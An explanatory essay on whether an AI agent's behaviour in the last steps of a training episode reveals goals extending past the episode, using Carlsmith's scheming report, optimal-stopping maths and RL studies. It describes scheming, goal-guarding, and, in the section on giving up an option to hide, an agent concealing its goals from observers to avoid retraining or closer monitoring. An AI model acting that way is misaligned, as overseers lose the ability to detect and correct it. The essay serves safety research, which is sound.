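# End-of-episode behaviour as evidence that an AI cares about what happens after the episode

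## Episodes, rewards and goals that outlast them

End-of-episode behaviour is what an artificial agent does in the last steps of an episode, a stretch of activity that its training scores as one unit. It interests AI safety researchers because it may be evidence of how far ahead the agent's goals extend. At the final step, an agent that values only what it can get before the episode ends has no reason to save anything for later, but one that also values what happens afterwards could well have a reason. This evidence needs careful interpretation because "episode" has two meanings that are easy to confuse, and because training may itself work against goals that extend past the end of the episode.

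### Rewards, episodes and options

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. In the standard picture, set out in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives a description of the current situation (the state) and chooses an action, and one step later it receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. As the agent gains experience, the training algorithm updates the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In a large language model, the policy consists of the network's weights, and each update changes them slightly along a gradient, the calculated direction in which tiny adjustments would raise the reward.

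The quantity to maximise is, in the simplest case, the plain sum of the rewards still to come:

G(t) = R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T)

Here T is the final step, so the sum leaves out anything that happens after it. Sutton and Barto use the term "episodes" when an agent's activity divides naturally into parts that each have a final step, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Each episode ends in a terminal state, the environment resets, and the next episode begins independently of how the previous one ended. T can differ between episodes, so an agent may not know in advance which step will be its last. In chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end.

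An option here means a possibility for later action that the agent can keep or use up. (In reinforcement learning, the word also has a separate technical meaning, a packaged sequence of actions.) For example, a traveller may have credit on a city's transit card. On the second day of her holiday the credit is worth keeping, since she will need to get around. On the last afternoon she may as well spend it on a tram ride even where she could walk, unless she plans to come back next year. A coding agent faces a similar choice when it holds a database backup and needs disk space to finish its task. While work remains, the backup lets it undo a mistake. Once the last test has run, the backup can no longer improve the score, though it might still be useful to somebody.

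One of the textbook's examples shows the same thing in numbers. A robot collects empty cans in an office and runs on a battery that is either high or low. When the battery is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or return to its base and recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery finds more cans than waiting, but it may drain the battery, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. Recharging gives a reward of 0, so its only value is that it lets the robot search later with a full battery.

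The textbook's robot works without end. Suppose instead that its owner scores it in shifts and fits a fresh battery between them. Recharging on the last step of a shift is then a waste, because it brings no reward, while waiting by the door would sometimes bring in a can. If a robot that could see the clock still went to recharge, the rewards of that shift would not explain its choice. If the owner leaves the old battery in, however, the charge carries over into the next shift. Whether the robot has any incentive to care about the leftover charge then depends on how its training treats the boundary between shifts.

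### Two things called an episode

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, distinguishes two concepts of an "episode". One is the intuitive episode, a natural-seeming unit of time that developers have chosen to call an episode and at the end of which they give reward, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with a user.

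Training directly pressures a model to optimise for consequences that fall within a certain period, called the incentivized episode. This period extends past an action for as long as training measures the action's effects and the gradient depends on those measurements. Carlsmith gives an example of an upper limit. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, no update can have depended on anything an action caused more than six months later, so the incentivized episode lasted at most six months and may have been far shorter.

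A model can learn goals that extend beyond the episode, even though training responds only to what happens within it. Suppose developers train a model to get as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes, then reward it at the end. The model might learn the goal of getting coins in those ten minutes, but Carlsmith points out that it might instead learn the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time. As long as nothing in training forces a choice between coins now and coins later, both goals can lead to the same behaviour and the same reward. The longer-term goal could survive even if it earned slightly less reward, because training does not remove every small inefficiency. Carlsmith compares this to biological evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected for concern about the next trillion years, though some humans have that concern.

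The intuitive and the incentivized episode often coincide, because developers tend to choose a unit after which the environment resets, or one in which the model has no obvious way of affecting the next. But the two can differ. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that each day can either take a reward of 1 for itself or pass a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, where the developers have decided to call a day an episode. If training pushes this agent towards generosity, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Whether training does so depends on the learning algorithm, as experiments by Krueger and colleagues found in 2020. Selection on top of ordinary training can have a similar effect. If developers let a thousand agents play a hundred games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game, they exert at least some pressure to sacrifice early games for the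 last. Language models are a less artificial example. They learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, so it would be natural to call each prediction an episode. But the usual architecture gives them an incentive to prepare for later tokens while they process the current one.

Carlsmith worries that his terminology will lead readers to assume that the two kinds of episode are the same, and to take more comfort from that than they should. This worry also applies to end-of-episode behaviour. If training scored several sessions on the same codebase together, a coding agent that preserves its backup at the end of one session is earning its reward, but an observer might conclude that it cares about something training never rewarded.

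### What training does to goals that reach past the end

Carlsmith's basic argument against expecting such goals is that training, by definition, puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything beyond the incentivized episode, and that it will work against any such goal that leads the model to give up reward within the episode. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. The model calculates that the problem is more likely to be solved eventually if it uses the time to write an impassioned letter urging the world to solve it within the next century, so it writes the letter. It scores badly, and training corrects it.

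Carlsmith applies this argument equally to five-minute and month-long episodes, since a month of consequences is still far less than a trillion years of them. He does suspect that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, partly because they give a model more practice reasoning about distant effects, but he calls part of this suspicion a hazy intuition that he cannot justify.

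An important exception is a model that understands it is in training and for that reason sets out to get reward on the episode, which Carlsmith calls training-gaming. If it does so as a means to some later end, its long-range goal doesn't reduce its reward, so training doesn't penalize the goal. The best-known version is goal-guarding, in which the model behaves as training rewards to keep its goals from being changed. Before a model understands that much, developers can correct a long-range goal fairly simply. They can offer the gold-coin model the chance to give up coins now for more coins later, and update against it whenever it accepts. Once the model has that understanding, the same offer is much less informative because, as Carlsmith notes, a model that wants coins for all time might well refuse it as part of a longer plan.

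Even without any such plan, beyond-episode goals could appear for ordinary reasons. Goals do not have a time limit by default. A model might naturally learn the goal "Solve the problem I have been given", and a five-minute limit on the work does not imply that it stops caring about the solution after five minutes. Carlsmith adds that a model may not represent time in the units that matter for training. It may learn that it has a budget of 100 clicks or so many tokens, which leaves open how many hours or days that budget covers. Developers may also want long-range goals. Nobody can train a model on many year-long attempts to raise a company's profit, so developers might reward it after a short while for decisions that look likely to increase profit over the year, hoping that it comes to care about the full year's results.

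That last case is awkward for the first half of the basic argument, and a reader's comment under Carlsmith's post of his definitions addresses this weakness, objecting that the phrase "by definition" claims too much. A definition can settle which events cause the updates but not which goals the updates favour, so the commenter would prefer to call the unit the "incentivizing episode". Suppose developers had excellent tools for reading a network's internals and rewarded patterns that indicate concern for what happens after some time t. Every event that affected the gradient would lie before t, yet training would push towards goals beyond t about as directly as anyone could. The commenter concedes that the example is contrived, but the same thing could happen less visibly wherever a goal beyond the episode correlates with high performance inside it. On this view, it hardly matters which of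 two things training targets directly if the correlation between them is robust, just as keeping x small also keeps x² small, and vice versa.

The thread contains no reply from Carlsmith, but his text had already conceded part of the point. He accepts that a longer-range goal might earn more reward than a short-range one, for instance because it is simpler and leaves more capacity for finding coins, and that it is then more natural to speak of direct pressure towards it. He still calls the goal "beyond-episode" because it extends past the consequences that can causally affect the gradients. He also excludes cases where a supervisor predicts later consequences and bases the reward on that prediction. He admits that the boundary is hard to draw exactly and invites others to draw it better.

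The commenter seems to be right about the first half of the argument. Knowing where the incentivized episode ends does not tell anyone whether training favours goals that stop there. The second half holds up better. If a goal makes a model lose reward it could have had, and the model does not hide this by gaming its training, the updates will tend to work against that goal, whatever one calls the unit of time. But this only happens if the model faces such a sacrifice, and many training tasks may never pose one. So developers cannot tell from the training set-up alone how far their model's goals extend, and have to look at its behaviour.

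### Two kinds of agent, and why the last steps matter

An agent is on-episode if it values only outcomes within the incentivized episode, and beyond-episode if it also values outcomes after it. An on-episode agent does not need a concept of an episode. Carlsmith's example is a model that cares whether its answer to a question is honest and is indifferent to everything the answer goes on to cause. This model counts as on-episode because in practice it does not care what happens after the episode ends.

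The difference matters for safety because scheming requires goals that extend past the episode. Carlsmith used "scheming" to mean gaming one's training to gain power later, for oneself or other AIs. His rough guess was that the probability of scheming is about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, aware of its situation and trained by the standard methods of the time on varied, long tasks. A schemer would pretend to be well-intentioned on tests designed to reveal its motives, so good results on those tests would be weak evidence of good intentions.

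On-episode agents can still do harm. They can lie for reward, and Carlsmith observes that with month-long episodes they would have an incentive to join an attempt to seize control of the reward process if it would bring them reward within the month. But their schemes have to work before the episode ends, while a beyond-episode agent can behave impeccably for the whole of training and wait. A beyond-episode agent may also have no sinister purpose, like the model that still wants its mathematics problem solved in the sixth minute. Evidence that a model cares about what happens after the episode is therefore evidence of one ingredient of scheming, and the others would need separate evidence.

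For most of an episode, on-episode and beyond-episode agents share a reason to keep an option open, because it may earn them something before the end. A coding agent that keeps its backup at step 3 of 50 therefore reveals almost nothing about its goals. As the steps run out, this shared reason weakens, and the smallest immediate reward for which an on-episode agent will give up its option falls towards zero. A beyond-episode agent may also want to use the backup after the episode, and that reason does not weaken in the same way. One would therefore hope to see a gap open in the last few steps between agents that give up an option for a very small reward and agents that hold out for more, but only where the option survives the end of the episode. Whether such a gap is evidence about a model's goals depends on whether the model knew the end had come or was just repeating what it had done at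 every earlier step.

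## Why an optimal agent gives up its options as time runs out

We can calculate, by working backward from the last step to the first, how quickly an on-episode agent that can foresee the end of the episode should lower the value it places on an option.

### Working backwards from the last step

Let V(n, s) stand for the largest total reward that an agent can expect when it is in state s and n steps remain. When no steps remain, there is nothing more to collect, whatever the state:

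V(0, s) = 0 for every state s

With n steps remaining, the agent chooses the action with the best expected sum of two things, the immediate reward R and the value of the next state s′ with one step fewer to go:

V(n, s) = maximum over actions of the expected value of [ R + V(n−1, s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for a finite horizon. The zeros in the first line determine the values with one step remaining, which determine the values with two, and so on back to the start of the episode.

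Suppose two states differ only in whether the agent holds an option, such as a database backup. The option's value with n steps remaining is the difference between V(n, with the backup) and V(n, without it). When no steps remain, both terms are zero, and so is the difference. An agent that can delete its backup for a reward on the last step is therefore giving up something worth nothing, so any reward above zero is enough. This holds for any option and any task, as long as the agent chooses optimally and nothing after the last step counts.

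How an option's value falls to zero depends on the task. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, an option can't be worth more than n with n steps remaining, but within that limit its value can change in almost any way. A key to a door that opens only on the last step keeps its full value until then and loses all of it at once. A coding agent's backup may lose most of its value much earlier, once the agent has made its last risky edit.

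The same reasoning applies to acquiring options, because giving up reward for an option is worthwhile only if enough time remains for the option to bring in more. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes this point about AI systems that could influence the people whose preferences they serve. Exerting influence means forgoing other benefits, and over a short horizon the gains may not have time to exceed what the system gives up. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that plans only N steps ahead and so never invests in capabilities that need more than N steps to produce a net benefit. That agent runs indefinitely, however, and plans N steps ahead again at every step, so it never reaches the end of its horizon and never starts trading its options for immediate reward. Short-sightedness alone therefore doesn't produce end-of-episode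 behaviour, which also requires a fixed end that the agent gets closer to.

### Five offers for one reserve

In a small example, an agent holds one unit of some reserve and will receive five offers for it, one per step. Each offer is a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agent must accept or refuse each offer at once and cannot return to one it has refused. An unspent reserve is worth nothing at the end.

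Let v(n) be the value of the reserve with n offers still to come, so that v(0) = 0. When the next of these offers arrives, n−1 will remain after it. The agent should accept if the offer is at least v(n−1), which is what the reserve will be worth if it refuses. Because offers are uniform, it refuses with probability v(n−1). When it accepts, the offer lies on average halfway between v(n−1) and 1. Adding the two cases together gives

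v(n) = v(n−1) × v(n−1) + (1 − v(n−1)) × (1 + v(n−1))/2 = (1 + v(n−1)²)/2

The threshold for each offer is the value of the reserve with the offers that come after it.

| Offer | Offers still to come | Threshold | Chance that the agent still holds the reserve when the offer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.742 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.695 | 74% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.625 | 52% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 32% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 16% |

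An agent that follows this rule earns 0.775 on average. Taking the first offer would earn 0.5, and seeing all five offers in advance and picking the best would earn 0.833. Two thirds of the threshold's fall comes between the fourth and fifth offers, so an observer who missed the final step would see only a modest decline.

Mathematicians call this the Cayley-Moser problem. In 1875 Arthur Cayley asked how best to draw lottery tickets from an urn if you can stop after any draw. Gnedin (2026) writes in *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* that this was the first problem of its kind, and that Cayley solved it for up to four draws by working backwards. Moser studied the version with uniform offers, and *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (2019) traces the recursion above to his 1956 paper. In *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers*, Katriel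 (2025) describes a seller with a deadline who gets some "salvage value" if the item hasn't sold by then. For a concert ticket or perishable food, this value is zero. If the reserve were still worth something to the agent after the episode, v(0) would be above zero and all the thresholds would be higher.

In long episodes, an optimal agent seldom has an option left to give up at the end. Gnedin shows that as the number of offers grows, the agent stops on average about a third of the way through. The chance that it still has its option after a fraction f of the offers approaches (1 − f)², which is only 1 per cent when a tenth of the offers remain. Testing what such an agent does on the last step therefore usually requires setting up the episode so that it still has its option then. If it still has the option without this intervention, the likely reason is a run of poor offers, which is no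 evidence about its goals.

In Katriel's own version, offers arrive at random times, so the seller knows how much time is left but not how many offers will come. If offers are uniform and the salvage value is zero, the threshold is m/(m + 2), where m is the expected number of offers before the deadline. This gives 0.667 when m is 4, 0.333 when m is 1 and 0.048 when m is 0.1. These thresholds are lower than those in the table because another offer may never arrive, but they also fall to zero at the deadline.

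Katriel also shows that if even the worst possible offer is well above zero, the seller's threshold drops below it before the deadline, and the seller then accepts any offer. For offers between 0.5 and 1, this happens when the seller can expect about 1.1 more offers. The threshold keeps falling after that, but an observer can't detect the decline because the seller no longer rejects anything.

Financial options work in much the same way. An American put gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, say 100, at any time until an expiry date. If the share trades at 97, exercising the right earns 3. With months to go, the holder may do better to wait, since the share could fall further. On the expiry date, waiting has no value, so the holder should take the 3. The share price at which the holder should exercise rises as expiry approaches, so the holder accepts a smaller and smaller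 profit. Uys (2005) discusses this rise in a dissertation on pricing such options.

Without a deadline, this pattern disappears. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, considers a seller who pays c for each offer and can wait for as many as they like. After each refusal the seller faces the same problem as at the start, so the threshold for accepting an offer never changes. For offers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and c up to 0.5, the threshold is 1 − √(2c). If c is 0.02, the seller should hold out for 0.8 at both the first offer and the hundredth. The chapter also finds a constant threshold for stock options with no expiry date.

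For the threshold to fall, the agent must also be able to tell when the episode will end. Suppose that each offer has a one-in-five chance of being the last, so that an episode contains five offers on average, and that the agent learns an offer was the last only after responding to it. The same method then gives a threshold of 0.5 for every offer. An agent that cares about nothing beyond the episode will therefore refuse an offer of 0.4 even on what turns out to be the last step, which is the right choice given what it knew.

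### Agents that can tell the time

Simulated agents learn to give up future options for immediate reward near the end of an episode if they can observe the time remaining. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) compared ordinary agents with "time-aware" ones, which receive the remaining time as part of their input, in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that an agent trained on a fixed period has an objective that covers only rewards up to the time limit, so it could learn to take more risks as the limit approaches.

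Their simplest example is the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there brings a penalty of 1. The episode lasts a fixed number of steps, T. The best policy is to stay in A for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one, because the episode then ends before any penalty arrives. The agent keeps the option of staying out of B until the last step, when it gives up that option for the reward of 1.

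In the Queue of Cars problem, the agent drives a car stuck behind slow traffic, nine slots from its exit. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. Staying in the queue is safe and has a 50 per cent chance of moving the car forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80 per cent chance of moving it forward, but also a 10 per cent chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode. Pardo and colleagues found that a time-aware agent learned to choose optimally between the two actions based on the time and distance left. Ordinary agents learned worse strategies, which varied with the random starting point of training.

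The best action can change when one fewer step remains. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit. On the last step, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and staying in the queue with probability 0.5, so the agent should overtake. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first. Staying now and overtaking on the next step if necessary succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking now, and trying again if the car has neither advanced nor crashed, succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. A crash matters only because it prevents another attempt, and on the last step no further attempt is possible anyway.

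However, an optimal agent in this problem should sometimes take risks from the first step. If it is nine slots away with nine steps left, it has to move forward at every step to succeed. Overtaking throughout gives it a 13 per cent chance of success, while staying in the queue gives it about 0.2 per cent.

One example is the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. In 300-step episodes, the time-aware agent hopped normally until just before the limit, then threw itself forward to gain extra distance, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. Balance was useful only for further hopping, so at the end the agent gave it up for distance. Lunging at the end is the right solution only if the time limit is part of the task. If the limit is just a convenience of training, developers can use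 bootstrapping, which adds an estimate of later reward to the reward earned before the limit.

An agent that cannot tell the time cannot learn any of these policies, because a policy chooses actions on the basis of what the agent observes. In the Last Moment problem, state A looks the same on the first step as on the last, so the agent must treat both alike. If it always jumps, it jumps on the first step and collects penalties for the rest of the episode. Pardo and colleagues conclude that the best it can do is to stay in A for ever. (There is a small exception when T is 2, where tossing a coin at each step earns 0.25 on average. With three or more steps, randomising only makes things worse.)

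In the five-offer example, an agent that cannot count the offers has to use the same threshold for all of them, and the best threshold is about 0.585. It still earns 0.738 on average, close to the optimal 0.775. But it refuses an offer of 0.5 on the last step, and in about 7 per cent of episodes it finishes with its reserve unspent. This could mislead an observer into thinking that the agent is saving for later, although it values nothing after the end.

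Lack of time information also disrupts learning. Many training algorithms estimate the value of a state partly from their estimate for the next state. When two moments look identical but only one comes just before the time limit, the algorithm sometimes counts future reward and sometimes doesn't, so it learns an inaccurate average. In one of the experiments by Pardo and colleagues, an agent on a small grid had three steps to reach a goal worth 20 points or another worth 50, and it lost 1 point for each move. The time-aware agent stayed where it was if both goals were out of reach. The ordinary agent, which had no time information, moved towards the nearest goal and lost a point at every step, because its value estimates for squares too far away still included reward from the goal. In a pole-balancing task, the time-aware agent learned that its expected reward declined towards the end, while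 the ordinary agent's estimate stayed the same throughout.

An agent may be able to tell when the end of an episode is near even if its input leaves out the remaining time. Pardo and colleagues note that if the time limit never varies, the agent only needs to know how much time has passed, which it could measure for itself. Some observations, such as how far a robot has travelled, also correlate with elapsed time, and an agent that remembers earlier observations can partly make up for the missing information.

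### When caution rises near the end

Running out of time can make an optimal agent more cautious rather than more reckless. Suppose a coding agent's reward depends only on the final state of its code, and it is considering a risky edit. The edit has a 0.8 chance of working, which adds 0.2 to the score. Otherwise it breaks something, which lowers the score by 1 unless the agent repairs the damage in time. Each remaining step gives the agent a 0.5 chance of repairing it. The expected gain from the edit is therefore 0.06 if one step remains for repairs, but −0.04 if none does, so the optimal agent avoids the edit when it has no time left for repairs.

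With no steps remaining, the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.04, so the agent should leave the code alone. With one step remaining, half of the failures are repaired, and the expected gain is 0.16 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.06. The gain rises to 0.11 with two steps and 0.135 with three. An on-episode agent should therefore make the edit on any step except the last.

In the Queue of Cars, a driver that crashes loses only its remaining chances, which are worth less the later the crash happens. A broken edit instead lowers the final score by a fixed amount, and the agent needs time to avoid that loss.

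This is consistent with the Bellman argument, because the ability to make repairs is an option whose value also falls to zero. Suppose the agent can only make repairs if it has a backup. Without one, the edit is never worth making, so the backup is worth the edit's expected gain. That is 0.135 with three steps remaining after the edit, 0.11 with two, 0.06 with one, and zero with none. On the last step, the agent should leave the working code alone and delete the backup for any reward, however small. It therefore grows more cautious with the code as it becomes more willing to give up the backup. Caution near the end can be evidence of goals beyond the episode only if what the agent protects no longer affects its score.

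### The horizon in theorems about power-seeking

The best-known theorems about AI systems keeping their options open also depend on how far ahead an agent looks. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and prove that in environments with certain symmetries most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Their agents never reach a last step, and a discount rate between 0 and 1 sets the weight of future rewards. At 0, only the next reward counts, and if rewards are distributed alike across states, an action that leads to many options is no more likely to be optimal than one that leads to few. The theorem on keeping options open covers all discount rates but requires symmetries that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. Their conclusion that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown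 applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. For discount rates close to 1, they only conjecture that agents will tend to accumulate resources, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) repeats both qualifications when it restates the argument. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the action that gains most power can change with the discount rate, and that an agent may gain power in order to spend it, as a consumer does with money. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that power does not rank all the options an agent might face, so a tendency to seek it often leaves behaviour unpredictable. Turner, Smith and colleagues study policies that depend on the state and not on the time, so their theorems give no reason to expect an on-episode agent to keep its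 options open at the last step.

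## How caring about what comes after the end changes the last steps

An option still held when the episode ends is worth nothing to an on-episode agent. A beyond-episode agent may value it differently. The agent's carry-over value, k, is how much such an option is worth to it, in units of reward. The Bellman equation is the same for both agents, and only the starting value of the backward calculation differs.

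That end value depends on the problem. *An unexpected connection between branching processes and optimal stopping* considers a statistician who must pick one of n numbers as they appear. It sets the value of continuing past the last number to minus infinity, because the statistician has to stop by then. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) notes that in economic models of how people spend their savings over a life of known length, the wish to leave something to heirs enters through the end value.

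### The five offers again, with k = 0.4

Suppose the agent in the five-offer example values an unspent reserve at 0.4 after the end. It should then refuse a last offer below 0.4, and its other thresholds follow from the same recursion, starting from v(0) = 0.4.

| Offer | Threshold if k = 0 | Threshold if k = 0.4 | Gap | Chance that the agent with k = 0.4 still holds the reserve when the offer arrives |
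|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.742 | 0.762 | 0.02 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.03 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.668 | 0.04 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 37% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 21% |

Because the offers are uniform between 0 and 1, the gap between the two agents' thresholds is the probability that they respond differently to an offer. Only one in fifty first offers falls between 0.742 and 0.762, where the on-episode agent accepts and the other refuses. At the last step, four in ten offers fall between the two agents' thresholds.

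The carry-over value k has little effect on the early thresholds because the agent will probably have spent its reserve before the end. At the first offer, the chance that the agent will refuse all four later offers is about 11 per cent, so raising k by 0.01 raises the first threshold by only about 0.001. At the last offer, the threshold is k itself, so an observer could measure k directly by varying the size of that offer.

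Holding out reduces the agent's reward within the episode. It finishes with its reserve unspent in about 8.5 per cent of runs, which never happens to the on-episode agent, and it earns 0.756 on average instead of 0.775, a loss of 2.5 per cent. By its own standards the agent still does better, because the reserves it keeps are worth another 0.034 on average, which brings its total to 0.790.

With a single offer, the same agent earns 0.42 instead of 0.5, a loss of 16 per cent. Longer episodes make both the loss and the unspent reserves much rarer:

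| Offers in the episode | Runs that end with the reserve unspent | Episode reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 0.3% |

So the behaviour that distinguishes a beyond-episode agent is clear at the last step but rare in long episodes, at least where the agent has many chances to cash out. Its rarity depends on the number of those chances, not on the length of the episode itself. A coding agent may work for hundreds of steps and have only one chance, at the very end, to earn anything by deleting its backup, which makes its case like the one-offer example.

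### An agent that returns the key

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give a formal model of an agent that values what others can do after it has finished. Their aim was to make agents safer by having them take account of their effects on others. The agent receives its own reward at every step, multiplied by a coefficient α₁. When it reaches a terminal state s′, it also receives

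γ × α₂ × (the average future return that others can expect, starting from s′)

Here γ is the discount factor. Both γ and α₁ were 1 in the experiments. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much the agent values the others' prospects. If α₂ is 0, the agent is an ordinary on-episode agent.

In the main experiment, two agents enter a small grid world one after the other. Each has to collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in a locked factory, and leave. There is only one key, so if the first agent leaves with it, the second can't make its box. With α₂ at 0, the first agent learned to leave with the key. With α₂ above 0, it put the key back on its way out. At higher values, it also brought spare wood to the factory, losing 12 points by doing so, and left the key near the door where the second agent would enter.

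In another experiment, a little concern for the second agent is enough to make the first return the key. Both agents are now in the world together, and the first also receives α₂ times the second's reward as it comes in. If the first agent keeps the key, it scores −24 and the second scores −123. If it returns the key, the scores are −25 and −33. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent should return it once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Once α₂ exceeds 1, it should let the second agent use the key first, which lowers its own score by a further 8 points and raises the second's by another 8.

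In the five-offer example, the carry-over value k is 90 × α₂ and the offer is 1. k therefore combines how much the agent cares with how much is at stake. An observer who measured only k could not tell whether an agent that returns the key cares deeply about the next agent, or cares very slightly and knows that the key matters a great deal.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also suggest reading α₂ as a "budget", the amount of reward the agent will give up so that somebody else can do a task later. In their example, five other agents may want to enter a mail room. With α₂ at 1, the agent leaves the key in the nearest room, which two of the five can enter. At 5 it takes the key farther, to a room that four can enter, and at 25 it goes farther still, to the common area, which is open to everyone.

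These agents earn reward for being considerate, so an agent that wanted only reward would behave the same way. The experiments show what an agent with a carry-over value does at the end, but they are not evidence that ordinary training would produce such an agent.

An agent may also try not to finish the episode at all if what follows has negative value for it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, but they prove that an optimal agent will still finish if every step gives it a negative reward, it does not discount the future, and finishing is always possible.

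A carry-over value can make an agent acquire options as well as keep them. On the last step of its shift, the can-collecting robot would give up as much as k in reward to recharge a battery that stays in for the next shift. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found an unwanted form of this incentive. They reward an agent for remaining able to do possible later tasks, so that it does not, for instance, break a vase it might later need for flowers. But if a person nearby is eating, any later task that involves the food will become impossible, so the agent has an incentive to take the food away. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's later abilities with those it would have had by following a default course, such as doing nothing.

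### When the difference can show

A carry-over value can affect behaviour only if the option outlasts the episode. Krakovna and colleagues' method meets this condition because the later task starts from whatever state the current one left behind, so a broken vase stays broken. Many training environments instead reset everything. If a coding agent's computer is wiped after each session, the agent's backup disappears whether or not the agent deletes it. Even an agent that cares a great deal about next year's users then has no reason to keep the backup.

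The agent must also believe that the option will last. If it would value a surviving backup at 0.4 but thinks the backup has only a 50% chance of surviving, its carry-over value is 0.2, and it should accept an offer of 0.3 to delete the backup. A tester who knows that the disk is permanent and sees the deletion might wrongly conclude that the agent cares about nothing after the end.

Finally, an agent will keep its backup only if k, the value it places on keeping it, is larger than the reward for giving it up. If the agent gives up its backup for a reward of 0.5, that shows only that its k is below 0.5. Smaller rewards are more informative, because an agent that cares only about the current episode should accept any reward above zero if it knows it is on the last step.

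Letting options survive during training too has a drawback, because an agent that keeps its reserve may then start the next training episode in a better position. Some learning algorithms might come to favour keeping the reserve, just as some favour generosity in Carlsmith's example of an agent that can pass a reward on to the next day's agent.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that in simple tests they could stop learners from investing for later episodes by moving them between copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from its investment. This did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. Similarly, keeping an option is better evidence of a beyond-episode goal if options did not carry over between the agent's training episodes, because training could not then have rewarded the agent for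 keeping them. But an agent trained that way has less reason to believe that an option will last beyond the test.

### Giving up an option in order to hide

A beyond-episode agent may cash out even when all of this is in place, because refusing would reveal something about its goals. Let d be the loss it expects from holding on. This is the chance that somebody notices, multiplied by what the agent would lose if its developers then retrained it, replaced it or watched it more closely. On the last step, cashing out gives the agent the offer x, and holding gives it k − d. So it holds only if

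k − d > x

Suppose k is 0.4, and the agent thinks there is a one-in-four chance that someone will notice, in which case it would lose 1.2. Then d is 0.3, and the agent refuses only last offers below 0.1. If d is 0.4 or more, it accepts every offer, as an on-episode agent would.

An observer would learn little from the agent's earlier choices. If only an unspent reserve at the end attracts attention, the agent should calculate all its thresholds as though k were 0.1. Its first four thresholds are then within 0.005 of the on-episode agent's, and it finishes with its reserve unspent in 1.6 per cent of runs instead of 8.5 per cent.

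An on-episode agent does not care what happens after the episode, so d is zero for it when the retraining would come after the end. Only an agent with longer-range goals can lose anything by revealing them, and the more it hopes to achieve later, the more it can lose. The agents with the most worrying long-range goals may therefore be the least likely to hold on to an option when observed.

Carlsmith gives reasons to think d could be large for a schemer. People who caught one could study how it came about and use it to warn others. He suggests that schemers might avoid all misaligned behaviour until they are extremely confident that nobody will catch them, and that such confidence could be hard to reach while people are actively trying to trick them. But he doubts that every model with long-range goals would see the point of hiding them. A model that didn't would probably act on its goals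 openly, so an end-of-episode test could detect it.

Suppose that one model in five is a beyond-episode agent, and that half of these hide it by accepting a small last offer while the other half refuse. All other models accept. A model that accepts then still has an 11 per cent chance of being a beyond-episode agent, down from 20. If nine in ten of these agents hide it, the chance is 18 per cent, so the observer learns almost nothing from an acceptance. In both cases, a model that refuses is certainly a beyond-episode agent, but only because the example allows no other reason for refusing.

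Recent experiments suggest that models adjust their behaviour to what they believe graders reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's. Among versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run without safety training, this difference tended to be larger in later versions. In one test, a model had to break a promise to finish its task. Beliefs about what graders reward had much more effect on whether the late version kept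 its promise than on whether the early version did.

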